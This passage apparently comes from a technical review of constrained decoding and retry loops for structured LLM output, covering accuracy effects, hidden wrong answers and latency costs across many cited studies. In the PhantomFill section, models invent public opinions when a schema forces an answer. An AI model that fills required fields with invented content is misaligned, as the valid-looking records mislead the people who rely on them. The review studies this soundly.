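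Bugs in the engine that computes the mask can also lower accuracy. *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, by Robin Picard and colleagues at .txt, compares the masks of three engines at 431,966 points in real records. When the engines disagreed about a token, the researchers let an engine that had allowed it finish the record, then validated the result. If the record was valid, blocking the token had been an error. They counted 90,877 such errors for XGrammar, 1,470,773 for LLGuidance, and none for .txt's own engine, dotjson.

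On a set of function calls, Qwen3-14B scored 78.2% without a mask, 75.8% with XGrammar, 75.3% with LLGuidance and 80.2% with dotjson. Wrongly blocked tokens are a plausible reason for the losses, since the model may need one of those tokens. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that dotjson's developer decided which disagreements were bugs and which were deliberate departures from the standard, and excluded more than three million of dotjson's as deliberate. The method also can't detect an error that all three engines share.

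### Difficult problems and long schemas

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that requiring a format substantially lowers accuracy only when a model has little capacity to spare. Fan requested JSON from four models through the prompt alone, without token masks. On GSM8K, no model's score changed by more than four points. On 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON, but GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 88.7% to 52.5%.

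The JSON prompt was much longer than the free-text prompt, so Fan also asked the models for the same content in ordinary prose. This lowered GPT-4o mini's score to 53.7% and Haiku's to 80.7%. The rest of the loss under the JSON prompt therefore came from the format, not the longer instructions.

Most of Haiku's loss came from the 2,048-token limit, which 49% of its JSON answers reached. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku's score rose from 52.5% to 84.0%, within five points of its free-text score. GPT-4o mini's answers never reached the limit, and raising it barely changed the score, so the format must have affected that model in some other way.

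Schema size made a large difference. Fan's short schema had one reasoning field and an answer. The long one also had fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, its approach and a verification of each step.

| Model, hard mathematics | Free text | Short schema | Long schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 55.3% |
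| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 36.3% |

(The free-text scores differ slightly from those above because Fan ran the experiments separately.) The short schema barely lowered scores, even for the weaker models. The large losses occurred when a model had to solve a hard problem while filling in a long schema. Developers can often avoid these losses by deleting fields nobody will read.

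Sonnet's 93.0% may not be reliable. When Fan repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service because the other conditions stayed stable. The lower scores still leave some doubt about how well strong models handle long schemas.

Fan also disputes the idea that the best closed models have no format tax, and suggests that earlier tests were too easy for these models. On 133 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it answered in JSON. The net difference is seven problems, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Opus also lost four points on GPQA. These results fit Fan's view, but they are weak evidence on their own.

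### Why working matters

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer solution gives it more computation. It can also write out intermediate results and use them in later steps. A format can reduce these benefits even if it allows every correct answer.

Suppose the invoice schema had a field for the total in euros, and an invoice listed twelve amounts in dollars with an exchange rate. In free text, the model could add the amounts and then convert the sum. If the schema contains only a number field, the mask requires the model to start with a digit, so it has to guess the first digit of the total before writing any of the calculation. Adding a text field before the total would let the model write out the calculation first.

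Models often shorten their working even when the schema leaves room for it. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same questions and found that 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the free-text ones, with the typical answer 162 tokens shorter. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the format had shortened or lengthened them the most. In those groups, more than 40% did.

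The overall rate was 24.1% without a mask and 25.9% with one, further evidence that the mask does little additional harm. Both rates overstate the harm because the models ran at temperature 1, and some correct answers would have become wrong on a second attempt in free text too.

Fan looked at 81 problems that models solved in free text but not with the long schema. Haiku had usually left out steps, while GPT-4o more often kept the right approach but made an arithmetic error. Forced function calling left the least room for reasoning. GPT-4o mini wrote only the function's inputs and scored 10%, compared with 60% on the same problems in free text. When Fan made the function call optional, the model usually skipped it and scored 57%.

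There is also a theoretical reason to expect lower accuracy when a format leaves no room for reasoning. In *CRANE* (2025), Banerjee and colleagues prove that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, without reasoning tokens, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input, if each part can count its inputs. The class includes addition, but following seven objects through an arbitrarily long series of swaps is generally thought to be outside it, even though each swap is easy to work out on paper.

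The theorem covers a schema that allows only `A`, `B` or `C`, but not one that also has a text field of unlimited length. It also describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it can't predict how many points a model will lose on a particular test. Fan's results show a similar contrast, though. GPT-4o scored 17.0% when the JSON contained only an answer, and 58.7% when it also had a reasoning field.

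The distortion described earlier, where a mask favors some valid outputs over others, can add to these losses, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause in Lee and colleagues' tests. Nearly half of the unmasked outputs had the wrong format, so the masks had many outputs to change, yet they lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average.

### Letting the model reason first

If the required format interferes with reasoning, the obvious remedy is to let the model finish reasoning first. A model with a thinking mode can reason freely before it begins the JSON. A program can also make two calls, the first to answer in free text and the second to convert that answer to JSON.

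Lee and colleagues tested both. The table shows the change in MATH-500 accuracy, in percentage points, when models answered in JSON instead of free text. The figures are averaged here over their six open models, using the prompt that included both a grammar and examples. In the thinking row, both the JSON and the free text followed thinking.

| Method | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
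|---|---|---|
| One pass, no thinking | −8.3 | −10.7 |
| One pass after thinking | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Two passes, no thinking | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Both remedies removed nearly all of the loss, with or without a mask. Two passes were slightly more accurate than free text. The second call must sometimes have corrected or completed the first call's answer, since copying an answer into JSON can't make it more accurate.

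Across all the tests and formats, two passes improved the score in 42 of 72 cases and lowered it in two. Thinking improved the score in 43 cases and lowered it in 11, mostly on the logic puzzles. Thinking didn't help with writing, but two passes recovered part of the lost quality there. The second pass uses more tokens and takes longer.

Other experiments support the two-pass approach. Tam and colleagues found that most models kept nearly the same accuracy when they answered in free text and converted the answer afterwards, though Llama 3 8B sometimes made mistakes in the conversion. Fan combined both steps in one response by telling the model to reason before writing the JSON. On the hard mathematics problems, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to its 59.6% in free text. Haiku's rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, but a larger token limit had helped it about as much.

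The same idea can work inside a single masked response. Nguyen and colleagues let the model write freely until it produces a trigger, which is specific text that switches the mask on. According to Lee and colleagues, this recovers about as much accuracy as two passes do. *CRANE* adds rules to the grammar that permit reasoning. In both cases the program has to separate the reasoning from the record, and a trigger works only if the model writes it. Kimi K3's occasional malformed tool calls, mentioned earlier, may result from a missing trigger. An engine could insert the trigger itself once the reasoning reaches a length limit.

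Reddy and colleagues' draft-conditioned decoding first generates an unconstrained draft and then applies the mask while the model rewrites it. They analyze masking as a series of changes to the model's distribution. If the allowed tokens have a total probability $Z$ at some step, a standard measure of the change at that step, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln\frac{1}{Z}$$

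Suppose, for illustration, that the mask requires a digit for the invoice total, but the model is more likely to begin a calculation and gives digits a combined probability of only 5%. The change is then $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. If a draft in the prompt already ends with the correct total, digits might have a probability of 95%, which reduces the change to about 0.05. The mask still guarantees the format, but the model would probably have written a digit anyway. A mistake in the draft will usually carry over into the formatted output.

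### The cost to a retry loop

Reject-and-retry avoids the accuracy loss from masking but not the loss from asking for the format in the prompt. In Lee and colleagues' results for open models, asking for the format caused the larger loss, so switching from a mask to a retry loop with the same prompt would leave most of the average loss in place.

In a rough comparison of their figures, averaged over all the prompts, free text was correct 61.5% of the time, while formatted answers were correct 57.3% of the time without a mask and 55.7% with one. If correctness were independent of validity, one attempt would produce a record that was both valid and correct about 32% of the time without a mask and 51% with one.

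On the same assumption, retrying until every record is valid would give 57.3% correct answers, only 1.6 points more than masking, and would take nearly two attempts per record on average. The real result could be better or worse, because failures cluster on certain questions and the answers that ignore the format may have the most complete working.

A validator accepts fields in any order, so a retry loop won't normally reject an answer that comes before its reasoning. A constrained decoding engine that follows the schema's order can force the model to write the reasoning first. This may improve accuracy, as long as the developer has put the reasoning field before the answer field in the schema.

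Retries work better when a particular mask makes a model's accuracy collapse, as it did for GPT-5.4 nano with XML and for Llama-3.1-8B in Verma's test. Without the mask, both models still worked through the problems. A developer can detect such a collapse by running a few hundred typical inputs with and without the mask and comparing the answers as well as the share that parse.

Both methods can also apply strict rules to only part of the output. A retry loop can accept free text that ends in a small JSON object, then extract and validate only the object, and a grammar can allow the same layout. For an invoice whose fields the model only has to copy, reasoning in the free text may not be worth the extra tokens. Lee and colleagues expect smaller losses on simple extraction, and the function-call results are consistent with that. The reasoning is more likely to help when the model has to work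 something out, such as a total in another currency.

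## Does a guaranteed format hide wrong answers?

Some critics of constrained decoding worry mainly that wrong answers will go unnoticed. They argue that a failed check can show that the model is confused or that the input doesn't fit the schema. A mask removes that warning because it makes the model write a permitted value whatever the input. The output can then satisfy every enforced rule but have incorrect content.

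### An invoice in Swiss francs

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice in Swiss francs, but the schema allows only EUR, USD and GBP. At the currency field, the model gives `CHF` a probability of 96%, `EUR` 2%, `USD` 1.5% and `GBP` 0.5%. A mask blocks `CHF` and rescales the rest, so half of the records come out in euros, 37.5% in dollars and 12.5% in pounds. Every record is valid under the schema but has the wrong currency.

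Without a mask, the model almost always writes `CHF` and the validator rejects the record. With a limit of three attempts, resampling ends in a reported failure 88% of the time, and a person can then add francs to the list. But with a limit of 20, the program accepts a wrong currency 56% of the time instead of reporting a failure. Retry with feedback may lead to a wrong currency in fewer attempts, because the error message lists the three permitted codes and the model can pass validation only by picking one.

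### The dispute over a banana

Sam Lijin's *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence* brought this argument to a wide audience of programmers in December 2025. Lijin works for Boundary, which makes the BAML parser.

Lijin's main example is a shop receipt for bananas. Using OpenAI's native structured output, GPT-5.2 returned a price of 0.32 and a quantity of 1. When it wrote free text followed by JSON, the same model correctly returned a unit price of 0.69 and a quantity of 0.46. Both records would have passed a check that price times quantity equals the total, since 0.69 × 0.46 rounds to 0.32.

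The example is weak evidence against masks. Lijin's published code uses different prompts for the two modes, and only the free-text prompt includes an instruction to explain the reasoning first. The schema also doesn't specify whether "quantity" means a weight or a number of bananas.

If a user uploads a photograph of an elephant, a model writing freely can warn that the image isn't a receipt, but a strict receipt schema doesn't allow that warning. Lijin doubts that an error field solves this. The developer has to decide in advance what counts as an error, such as a missing total or one unreadable item out of eight, and a prompt that discusses errors at length may make the model report them too often.

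After criticism, Lijin narrowed the claim, saying that constrained decoding doesn't always give worse output but can easily turn visible parsing failures into subtle mistakes that users discover later. Lijin cited the company's own test of GPT-4o on function calls from the year before, in which BAML scored 93.63% and OpenAI's strict mode 91.37%. Simon Willison, commenting in the Hacker News thread *Structured outputs create false confidence*, was not fully convinced and asked for a more extensive formal evaluation of data extraction. Several studies from 2026 come closer to such an evaluation.

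### Valid records without a mask

Defenders of masks reply that a valid format was never evidence of correct content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving each a source text, a question and a schema, then comparing every value in the output with a verified answer. In the main test, the schema appeared only in the prompt. On 5,000 text questions, GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were right, and fewer than half of its records had every value right. The best model got 83.0% of values right. The scoring was strict (it counted "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American"), so some of these errors would be harmless in practice.

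A validator would have accepted nearly all of those records on the first attempt. Singh and colleagues tested three models on 115 meeting transcripts and found that turning on schema enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

### The Constraint Tax

The critics have a stronger case with small models, which break formats more often and so give a mask more failures that it can turn into well-formed wrong answers. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B on 1,000 short problems each, including two-step arithmetic, Boolean logic and keeping track of who holds an object. Each model answered in five modes. Three used free text, with full, brief or no reasoning. The fourth requested JSON in the prompt, and the fifth used a mask to enforce a schema containing only an answer field.

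| All three models | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

A program that accepts only valid JSON would get about the same number of correct answers with or without the mask. But it would reject 38.5% of the outputs without the mask and almost none with it, so it would accept many more wrong answers with the mask.

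The mask raised the accuracy of one model, SmolLM2, from about 13% to 18.7%. SmolLM2 often wrote malformed JSON without the mask. With it, the model's share of valid but wrong outputs also rose by 37 points. The two Qwen models lost 11.9 and 20.0 points of accuracy, and the larger Qwen2.5-3B lost 15.3. In a smaller trial, letting models reason before writing the JSON recovered accuracy, as it did in the studies of reasoning tasks.

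In Ray's most striking result, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 200 requests to schedule a meeting with valid JSON every time, whether the prompt asked for JSON or a mask enforced it. But it got the details right 91.5% of the time with the prompt and 48.0% with the mask. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. In one case, the model turned a request for a 30-minute meeting into a 180-minute one, which a calendar program would accept.

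A mask that enforced only the schema is very unlikely to have caused this, because all 200 unconstrained attempts were already valid and the mask would have had almost nothing to change. The engine may have imposed something stricter than the schema, such as a particular spacing or field order, or the two modes may have differed in some other way. Ray doesn't identify the cause. The errors are still a good example of what a validator can't detect, but the 43.5-point loss is better evidence about one software setup than about masking in general.

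### Structure and content by model size

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (September 2026), Akash Chavan found that masks improved content as well as format. Chavan ran five small models on 14 tasks with no constraint, with Outlines and with XGrammar, and scored schema validity and content separately. Both engines made every output valid.

| Model | Parameters | Valid, no constraint | Content, no constraint | Content, Outlines | Content, XGrammar |
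|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 92.9% | 87.1% | 92.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 78.6% | 77.1% | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 78.6% | 77.7% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 92.9% | 92.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The 1-billion-parameter Llama with XGrammar did better than the unconstrained 3-billion-parameter one, though the larger model kept a slight lead when both had a mask. Many of the unconstrained failures had the right answer in the wrong format. On a receipt, for example, two models wrote prices as text (`"4.98"`), and the mask made them write the same prices as numbers.

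Masking did not fix other errors. One prompt required a web search and an email, but Qwen3-0.6B called only the search function, with or without a mask, and the schema allowed a list with a single call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", because the scoring checked only that the field was present. The study also had only 14 tasks, so each was worth about seven percentage points, and only six had expected answers. Chavan's tasks mostly involve filling in or copying values, while Ray's require working out an answer, which probably explains much of the disagreement between them.

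### Training compared with a grammar

Ahn, Son and Yu (2026) used longer documents in *STAGE*. They took tables from spreadsheets, then had language models write a report around each one and design a matching JSON record. Software then checked every value in the record against the table. They tested Qwen3-4B on 851 such reports, trained it on about 18,500 others, and tested it again.

| Qwen3-4B | Valid | Values correct | Whole record correct |
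|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 92.1% | 69.1% | 38.4% |
| XGrammar | 95.2% | 66.9% | 34.3% |
| Trained, no constraint | 98.2% | 90.7% | 74.3% |

The first two rows leave out 53 schemas that XGrammar couldn't compile. The grammar raised validity by three points but lowered the share of fully correct records by four. Training raised that share by 36 points.

The training and test reports came from the same process, which favours the trained model. Results on real documents were mixed. With 74 invoices for political advertising, the trained model's records were valid at every document length, while the untrained model's validity fell to 84.8% on invoices of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. But the untrained model recovered more line items, especially from short invoices, because the trained one tended to end the list early. On 194 other business and government documents, training raised validity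 from 78.0% to 84.9% but lowered the share of correct values from 39.1% to 34.5%. Training can therefore hide errors, as a mask can. The training records contained no empty fields, so the model was not trained to leave a value blank when the document doesn't supply it.

### Do failed checks predict wrong answers?

A failed check is a useful warning only if outputs that fail are wrong more often than outputs that pass. None of these studies was designed to test that, but Ray also scored the answers inside invalid outputs, so we can make a rough comparison from the published figures. When the prompt requested JSON, 19.5% of valid outputs and 20.0% of invalid ones had the correct answer, so overall, failing the check did not help predict whether the answer was wrong.

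That average combines two opposite patterns. In Boolean logic, 82% of valid outputs were correct, compared with only 14% of invalid ones, so a format failure was a good sign that the answer was wrong. In arithmetic, 10% of valid outputs were correct, compared with 43% of invalid ones, perhaps because the outputs that broke the format included more step-by-step working. These figures pool three models, so some of the difference may reflect which model failed on which task.

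Singh and colleagues' enforcement test is consistent with Ray's average. Enforcement raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of valid records from 86.0% to 95.6%, while the share of correct values within valid records stayed at about 28%. The newly valid records seem to have been about as accurate as the others, though there were only about 11 of them.

*LLMStructBench* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. In its tests, the DeepSeek-R1 models sometimes left out fields and gave wrong values in the same output, which the paper attributes to a shared source of confusion. But even the largest model got at least one value wrong in about half of its runs, so some overlap would occur by chance.

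How an output fails probably matters more than whether it fails. In Amit Verma's study of retries, Markdown fences and excessive length accounted for 84% of failures, and neither is much evidence of whether the model understood the question. Only eight of the 1,126 failures involved a value outside a fixed list, like the Swiss francs. A program that logs which rule each output broke could send only the unexpected currency codes to a person.

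### Do retries let wrong answers through?

The clearest measurement comes from programming, where the validator is a set of tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that the rate of false positives, programs that pass the tests but contain errors, rises with the number of attempts. The attempts are independent, but models solve the easy tasks within a few, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to have passed by luck. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which builds on this work, notes that the best number of attempts is often small.

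The same thing should happen with invoices. Ordinary ones would pass at once, and the retries would go to those that don't fit the schema. A schema check is also a much weaker test of content than running a program, so the effect could be larger. But this is a guess, because Amit Verma didn't check whether the repaired records were correct, and the other extraction studies described here didn't use retries. Ray and Goyal point out that error messages don't help with mistakes the validator misses.

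### Adding an "unknown" option

A schema can let the model decline to answer by allowing a value such as `null` or "insufficient evidence". *PhantomFill* (Rana Muhammad Usman, 2026) tested whether models use this option. Thirteen models had to describe the public reaction to social media posts, but the input gave only the number of likes and replies, not what anyone had written. Any description of people's opinions was therefore invented. The table shows how often the models invented one.

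| Model | Free text | JSON with an "unknown" option | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

These schemas appeared only in the prompt, so no mask was involved. GPT-5.5's invented answers would have passed a validator on the first attempt, so a retry loop would have been no safer than a mask. Haiku's results best support the critics. When the schema had no "unknown" option, Haiku refused in prose all 40 times. Each refusal would have failed validation, while a mask would have prevented the model from writing it.

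Usman then ran five open-weight models with a mask that allowed "unknown" values. In 200 trials, none used one for the overall sentiment, the main themes or the sample quotation. Two models occasionally used one for a less important field, which shows that they were able to write it. Telling models not to infer sentiment also did not help four of six when the schema required an answer.

Whether GPT-5.5 invented an answer depended heavily on the type of field. Given support tickets with no transcript of the customer's call, it invented a sentiment in all 20 trials when a required field made it choose from a list. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. For the invoice, a developer could add `OTHER` to the list of currencies and a text field for the currency as printed. A model reading the Swiss invoice could then write "CHF" in the text field,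 and a validator could compare the two fields.

Even models that use a "None" option may use it less under a mask. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) asked small Qwen3 models to choose one of ten tools, or "None" if no tool fitted. The mask allowed all eleven answers. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model in English, switching from free generation to the mask raised correct tool choices from 26.0% to 43.0% but lowered correct "None" answers from 65.0% to 35.5%. Correct "None" answers fell clearly in four of the six combinations of model and language and did not rise clearly in any. The mask also stops the model after one line, which caused part of the loss.

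Lee also measured how much first-token probability the mask would have blocked. Below about 48%, this percentage didn't predict which correct "None" answers the mask would break, but above that it predicted them well. An engine could log the percentage and flag suspicious records, which would restore some of the lost warning. But formatting can inflate it. When Lee sent the same prompts in chat format, the typical percentage for the two larger models rose above 99%, mainly because they began by repeating a word from the prompt. The percentage would probably be more useful in the middle of a record, because the formatting is settled by the time the model reaches the currency field. A mask that blocks 96% of the probability there has almost certainly changed the model's answer.

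## What constraints and retries cost in time and tokens

Whether a mask or a retry loop uses less time and fewer tokens depends mainly on the acceptance rate and on how well the serving software keeps masking from slowing generation. In published measurements, masks halved the response time in one study and multiplied it by eight in another.

### How many calls a retry loop makes

Suppose each attempt passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the program stops after at most $n$ attempts. The first call always happens. The second happens only if the first fails, with probability $1-p$, the third only if the first two fail, and so on. The average number of calls per input is therefore

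$$1+(1-p)+\dots+(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

and the program ends without a valid output with probability $(1-p)^n$. With a limit of four attempts, this gives:

| Acceptance rate | Average calls | Inputs left without a valid output |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 | 1 in 100 million |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 1 in 16 |
| 10% | 3.44 | 2 in 3 |

At a 90% acceptance rate, retries can cut failures from one in ten inputs to one in 10,000 with 11% more calls. The average number of calls per accepted output, including calls on inputs that never succeed, is $1/p$, where $p$ is the acceptance rate, whatever the retry limit. On these assumptions, a developer could raise the limit without increasing the average number of calls per accepted output.

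### Inputs that keep failing

The assumption that attempts are independent is usually wrong. Suppose 99% of invoices pass with probability 0.99 on each attempt, and the other 1% never pass, perhaps because they are in Swiss francs. The average acceptance rate is 98%, so the formula predicts that about one invoice in six million will have no record after four attempts, but the actual figure is slightly more than one in 100.

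The average is still only 1.04 calls per invoice, so the problem isn't visible in the bill. But three quarters of the retries go to invoices that can't pass. Raising the limit from four attempts to ten would add another 0.06 calls per invoice, and almost none of those invoices would pass.

When acceptance rates differ between inputs, the average rate overstates the retry loop's reliability. Chavan checked for this in small models by repeating tasks at three temperatures, with three samples at each, and found that the format failures persisted. Resampling helps least at temperature zero, where the attempts are usually identical. An error message doesn't always help either. In Amit Verma's study, all 24 Claude Haiku 4.5 steps that used up their retries exceeded the same length limit on every attempt.

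Feedback can also make a loop succeed more often than the formula predicts. None of Haiku's first attempts passed in that study, so the formula would predict that it never passes, but retries fixed most of the failures. A developer should therefore measure the pass rates of first attempts and retries separately.

### Longer prompts and slower responses

Feedback also uses more input tokens, especially if the program keeps every failed answer and error message in the conversation, as Amit Verma's did. If the first prompt has $P$ tokens, and each failure adds an output of $O$ tokens and an error message of $E$ tokens, then $n$ attempts read a total of

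$$nP + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}(O+E)$$

input tokens. For an invoice prompt of 2,000 tokens, a record of 400 and an error message of 100, four attempts read 11,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for four rounds of resampling. Keeping only the latest failed record would hold each retry to 2,500.

Prompt caching reduces the cost of repeating a prompt. The server saves its computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins with the same tokens. Resampling and feedback both benefit because they leave the original prompt in place, but a program that inserts the error message at the top of the prompt loses most of the saving. Chen and colleagues point out that most proprietary APIs still charge for cached tokens.

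Averages also don't show how long the slowest requests take. If a call takes 4 seconds and 90% of attempts pass, the average wait is 4.4 seconds, but one request in ten takes at least 8 seconds and one in 100 at least 12. With a limit of four attempts, an invoice that can never pass takes 16 seconds to fail. Starting two attempts at once would give 99% of requests a valid record within 4 seconds, but it would nearly double the output tokens.

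A mask usually slows all requests by a similar proportion, which makes response times easier to predict unless an output fails to finish. If masked records normally took 400 tokens and one in 100 ran on to a 4,096-token limit, the average would rise only to 437 tokens, but that one record would take about ten times as long as the rest. Free generation can run on too. In Amit Verma's study, one of Claude Sonnet 5's attempts used all 4,096 tokens it was allowed and returned nothing.

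Small failure rates add up when a task has many steps. If an agent makes 20 calls and each fails 1% of the time, only 82% of tasks finish without a failure. Retrying failed calls would bring that close to 100% if each attempt is independent, but would leave it at 82% if the same calls fail every time.

In Amit Verma's three-step pipeline, Haiku completed 142 of 166 runs and used 9.36 attempts per completed run, counting the attempts in runs that failed. Claude Opus 4.8 used 3.15, close to the minimum of three. Almost all of Haiku's incomplete runs stopped at the second step, after the program had used time and tokens on the first.

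### What a mask adds to each token

When the CPU computes the mask while the GPU runs the model, the time for one step, according to *Attention Meets Reachability*, is

$$T_{\text{step}} = \max(T_{\text{model}}, T_{\text{mask}}) + T_{\text{sync}} + T_{\text{select}}$$

$T_{\text{sync}}$ is the time the two processors spend coordinating, and $T_{\text{select}}$ is the time to pick a token. If the model takes 7 milliseconds and the mask takes 1, computing the mask in parallel adds only the coordination time. Software that computes them one after the other takes at least 8 milliseconds.

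Geng and colleagues measured the speed of several engines with Llama-3.1-8B, handling one request at a time. On the function-call schemas, the typical figures were:

| Engine | Time to compile the schema | Time per token | Tokens in output | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4 ms | 65 | 1.08 s |
| Guidance | under 0.01 s | 6.4 ms | 42 | 0.50 s |
| llama.cpp | 0.05 s | 30.0 ms | 43 | 1.47 s |
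| Outlines | 3.48 s | 30.3 ms | 40 | 4.84 s |

Guidance inserted about 16 of its 42 tokens without running the model. That alone would lower the average only to about 9.6 milliseconds per token, so other differences between the setups probably contributed. More than half of the time saved came from shorter outputs. The unconstrained model wrote 23 more tokens, perhaps extra white space or text around the JSON, which took about 0.36 seconds at 15.4 milliseconds each.

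The software dates from late 2024. Each schema appeared only once, so Outlines had to compile every one. A company that processes thousands of invoices with one schema would compile it once and save the result. Agents benefit less from saved schemas if their available tools change with every request. For two common tool-call formats, *XGrammar-2* reports compile times of about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar.

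In Chavan's 2026 tests, the engines also differed widely. XGrammar compiled ordinary schemas in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by 1.6–3.7% on most models. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average, and up to 19.5 seconds for the most complex schema, and slowed generation by 9–13% on four of the five models. Chavan ran the models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is slow compared with a production server, so the same masking work would probably take a larger share of generation time on faster software.

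### Masks on a busy server

A production server handles many requests together, in a batch. The GPU can process a larger batch in nearly the same time, but every request still needs its own mask. Luv Verma measured the effect on version 0.23 of vLLM, having predicted that JSON constraints would at least halve the number of tokens generated per second. The actual slowdown was much smaller:

| Model | Requests at once | Tokens per second, free | Tokens per second, masked | Slowdown |
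|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 1,155 | 908 | 1.27× |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 4,387 | 3,685 | 1.19× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 1,121 | 1,063 | 1.05× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,460 | 4,156 | 1.07× |

These rates imply that an unconstrained step took about 7 milliseconds at either batch size. For Qwen, the constraint added 1.9 milliseconds with eight requests and 1.4 with 32. For Llama, it added 0.4 and 0.5. If the server had computed the masks one after another without overlap, the added time should have roughly quadrupled. A fixed delay, such as waiting for the CPU and GPU to coordinate, fits these figures better, but Verma measured only total speed, which can't confirm the cause. The results do show that masking added time on this software, although Dong and colleagues described XGrammar in 2024 as enabling "zero overhead structure generation".

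In other tests, masking caused a larger relative slowdown with bigger batches and smaller models. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* explains that both reduce the model's own computing time per token, so masking takes up more of the total. In *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), XGrammar reduced Qwen3-0.6B's speed by 10.3–15.4% with 32 requests at once. Masking therefore causes the largest relative slowdown in small models, although they also tend to need it most.

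Restricting output to a long fixed list of values can be especially slow. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) arrange the permitted values in a tree and store a mask at every branch. Their method computed a mask in 0.65 microseconds, compared with 5.8 for XGrammar and 73 to 141 for LLGuidance. Computing masks one at a time for a batch of 128 requests would take about 0.7 milliseconds with XGrammar. With LLGuidance it would take 9 to 18 milliseconds, which is longer than a whole model step in Luv Verma's tests. A server can shorten this by spreading the work over several CPU cores.

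With 256 concurrent requests, vLLM completed 219 requests per second using the tree and 7.5 using XGrammar. Xu and Bouyarmane attribute a factor of seven in this speedup to faster masks. The rest came from bypassing vLLM's usual code for constrained output, so the software around an engine can cause much of the delay.

### Why one study found an eightfold slowdown

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, reported a far larger slowdown. They ran three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, using vLLM on a hosted service. JSON-constrained responses took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as free-text answers generated for the same questions without a system prompt.

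Longer outputs may explain part of the eightfold delay, because Galeone and colleagues measured the time for a whole response rather than for each token. They probably don't explain all of it, because outputs were capped at 512 tokens, only 3.4 times the length of a 150-token answer. Slow software could also explain the delay. In Geng and colleagues' tests, Outlines took 4.5 times as long as free generation, mostly because of compilation. Galeone and colleagues don't name their grammar engine or vLLM version, so it's impossible to tell whether the server compiled the schema for every request or failed to compute the masks while the model was running. Their result is a good reason to time a hosted service before relying on it, but Luv Verma's tests show that vLLM can do much better.

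The same study proposes a faster alternative in which a program repeatedly tests a prompt and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite it. With the rewritten prompts, 84–87% of the small models' answers were both correct and valid, and responses took 0.71 to 1.06 times as long as the original free-text responses. Constrained decoding without a system prompt reached only 15–52%, though the prompts in those runs didn't describe the format that the mask enforced.

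Rewriting the prompt took about 5,000 to 10,000 calls to the target model for each model and test, an expense a company could recover over many requests. Sometimes a simpler fix is enough. GPT-4o scored 0% with the original JSON prompt because it put a Markdown fence around every answer, and 95.2% with the rewritten prompt. But when Galeone and colleagues used a more forgiving parser on the original answers, 95.7% were correct, so removing the fence would have worked as well as rewriting the prompt, with almost no extra computation.

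### Repair cycles with and without constraints

*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) compares the same repair loop with and without constraints. The benchmark mainly tested a compact new data format, but also compared plain JSON with a provider's JSON mode on 21 models. Each model created four records, including an invoice, from a written description, and repeated the set ten times at temperature zero. If a record was wrong, the program sent it back with an error message, up to three times.

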